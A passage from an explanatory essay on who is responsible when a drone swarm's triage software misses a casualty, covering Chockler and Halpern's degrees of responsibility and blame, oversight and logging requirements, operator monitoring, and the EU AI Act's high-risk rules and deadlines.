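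The same calculation applies to the drones. If none reports, one other drone would have to report before drone 1's silence became decisive, so k is 1 and each drone has degree 1/2. If only drone 4 reports, any of the others could have supplied the second report, so each of them has k = 0 and degree 1. Drone 4 has degree 0 because its report didn't help to cause the missed alert. In general, when an alert needs m reports and only r drones report, each silent drone has degree 1/(m − r), provided the team has at least m drones.

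These numbers measure how close each drone came to being decisive, not its share of the fault. The four degrees add up to 2 when no drone reports and to 3 when one does. If 40 drones had stayed silent instead of four, each would still have degree 1/2. A drone with its camera pointing the wrong way would have the same degree as one that filmed the woman clearly but didn't recognise her as a person.

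The calculation can include people too. Suppose an engineer set the alert threshold at two reports when it could have been one. If one drone reported the woman, the lower threshold would have produced an alert, so the engineer's choice has degree 1. If no drone reported her, an alert would have required both the lower threshold and one report, so the choice has degree 1/2. The calculation can't show the engineer's part if the model leaves out the threshold.

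### What people knew beforehand

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility because blame depends on what someone knew before acting. A person's degree of blame is the average of their degrees of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

Suppose the engineer expected that when drones flew over a casualty, at least two would report 90% of the time, exactly one would report 8% of the time and none would report 2% of the time. The engineer's degree of blame for a missed alert is then

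$$0.08 \times 1 + 0.02 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.09$$

Suppose the engineer should have requested tests in dust, and those tests would have put those figures at 50%, 30% and 20%. Judged by what the engineer should have known, the degree of blame rises to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on either what someone knew or what they should have known, as when a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect.

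This still isn't moral blame, because the definitions deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. The higher threshold might have saved other people by sparing crews from false alarms, but the formula doesn't count that in the engineer's favor. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later definition of causality that also considers what is normal, since this affects what people are willing to call a cause.

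Chockler and Halpern's measure matches some of people's judgements about groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, including a game in which players counted triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility to individuals better than two simpler models did. That makes it a reasonable description of how people judge, but people's judgements can be unfair.

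The measure may be more useful to engineers before a flight. Chockler and Halpern suggest it as a guide to fault tolerance, because a system can't do without a part that has degree 1. If three drones report a casualty and two reports are enough, each report has degree 1/2, and losing any one of them wouldn't stop the alert. A specification could therefore require at least three drones to search each place. That would help only if their failures had different causes, since the same dust might obscure the view of all three cameras.

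### Requirements that a team can test

Longo gives an example of how to divide responsibility. Interface engineers must communicate uncertainty faithfully, operators must decide when to intervene, commanders must set objectives and acceptable risks, and the organisation must provide procedures, training and review. Each person's responsibility should match their actual ability and authority. The example doesn't include a clinician, although one of the report's closing questions is who carries clinical responsibility for the triage category a drone assigns. A specification for remote triage should state who carries that responsibility before anyone uses the system.

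For the woman's case, a specification might include the following.

| Subject | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Named roles | Before take-off, a named person answers for each of the labels, the alert threshold and the order of visits, and can change it | Ask each person what happens when a pulse reading fails |
| Handover | Every unresolved casualty stays with one person until another accepts the case by name | Change shifts during a drill and look for casualties whom nobody has accepted |
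| Logs | Each entry includes the readings, any missing or inferred values, what the screen showed, for how long, and how many casualties were waiting | Ask an outsider to reconstruct a decision from the log |
| Power to intervene | The operator can order another pass, choose "cannot tell" or ask for a crew | Plant wrong labels and count how many the operator changes |
| Review | Within a fixed time, reviewers identify the kind of failure and name who must change what | Check at the next drill whether the changes were effective |

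Handovers between people and software need the same care as shift changes. If the software takes over some of an overloaded operator's casualties, someone must still be responsible for them. Otherwise a casualty can be left with nobody, as with the two drones that each left because the other was watching.

A person whom the drones never detect has no entry in the log, so the log should also record the places the drones couldn't see, such as rooms and spaces under debris. Longo warns that being visible to the system may gradually come to mean being eligible for rescue. A service could counter this by sending crews to some of the unseen places and including those places in its public account of the disaster.

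Reviewers should also look beyond average accuracy. Longo recommends measuring missed detections, unusable readings and casualties whose priority category changes. The report also recommends letting affected people challenge a triage system, with access to information about its data and performance. The woman's family could then ask how often pulse readings fail on people covered in dust, which the entry at 14:07 doesn't show.

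### Control on paper

These requirements might only produce better paperwork. Longo partly shares this worry, warning that procedures can "merely demonstrate control on paper". The report also cites Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight may encourage rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff.

The objection is largely right about confirmations. Suppose 10% of the software's labels are wrong, and an operator never rejects a correct one. If the operator catches 80% of the wrong labels, about 2% of the approved labels will be wrong. If the operator catches only 10% of them, about 9% will be wrong, so the approval step barely reduces the error rate. The second operator's log will contain fewer rejections, but so would the log of a careful operator with better software. The organisers of a drill can distinguish the two by planting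 errors, because they then know which labels are wrong.

Logs are more useful when they record what people could see and know as well as the commands they gave. In Melbourne, a list of commands would have implicated only the pilot, but the recording of the screen and microphone let investigators look beyond the pilot's actions.

A useful log has to show when control was missing. The woman's log can't do that, because it records an approval the same way whether the operator studied the evidence for a minute or never saw it. Even a good log changes nothing unless somebody has the authority and the duty to act on it, so the review requirement has to name that person.

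### Monitoring the operator

More detailed logs can also become surveillance of the operator. STEADFAST is exploring systems that adjust the swarm's autonomy based on an estimate of the operator's mental state. These may use brain activity and eye movements as well as the heart rate and breathing that OFFSET's algorithm measured.

Longo raises four concerns about this. An employer could reuse the data to decide on promotion or discipline, and staff in a hierarchy may not feel free to refuse. Operators may not be able to find out why the software changed the level of autonomy. If the software regularly takes over difficult cases, operators lose the practice they need to judge such cases well. Models built around neurotypical people may also be inaccurate for other operators, and the software may then take work away from them without good reason.

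After the woman's death, evidence of overload could protect the operator from unfair blame, but an employer might use the same evidence to declare the operator unfit. Recording the number of casualties waiting and the seconds spent on each label would avoid much of this problem, because it would show that the job was too much for one person without measuring the operator's body. A service that still wants physiological data should limit what the data can be used for, set a date for deleting it, and let operators see and reverse any change in autonomy.

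An operator who is cleared of blame may still be harmed. Longo cites research that found operators can feel remorse even when they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. Close-up images of people they can't help may make the remorse worse, so a review should support the operator as well as question them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act turns some of these requirements into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include in this category AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their order of priority, and AI that triages emergency patients. Search and rescue organisations may count as emergency services.

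The developer of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, make sure it performs accurately, and design it so that people can oversee it. Access Now adds that the system must go through a conformity assessment before anyone sells it or puts it into service. Organisations that deploy the system must use it correctly, provide human oversight, monitor its operation and, in some cases, inform the people affected.

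Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 12 requires automatic logs but doesn't specify in detail what a triage log must contain, so a rescue service would still have to require that the log record missing pulse readings.

Whether drone search falls under these rules depends on what the software is for.

| Purpose of the software | Status under the draft guidelines |
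|---|---|
| Forecasting where a wildfire may spread, with no link to dispatch | Not covered |
| Showing a commander where casualties are and their body temperature | Covered, but exempt if it only presents facts |
| Sorting casualties by urgency | High-risk |
| Recommending where to send crews | High-risk |

The system that labelled the woman would therefore be high-risk. The operator's approval wouldn't change this, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A developer also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting detection and triage into separate modules, because the guidelines treat modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision.

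The exemption for displays that only present facts is hard to apply to search, because software has already classified a shape as a person before a casualty appears on the map. If the four drones don't detect the woman, the commander will see an accurate list of everyone else, and she may die as she did when the software mislabelled her. The Commission's distinction between presenting facts and setting priorities makes sense for triage, but the Commission underestimates how much a search depends on detection.

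The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), stand-alone systems for dispatch and triage now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already regulated under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. A triage system that counts as a medical device could fall into the later group. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the duties might apply to swarm software in a fire service but not to the same software in an army. A rescue service that buys a triage system before December 2027 would need to write the duties into its contract.
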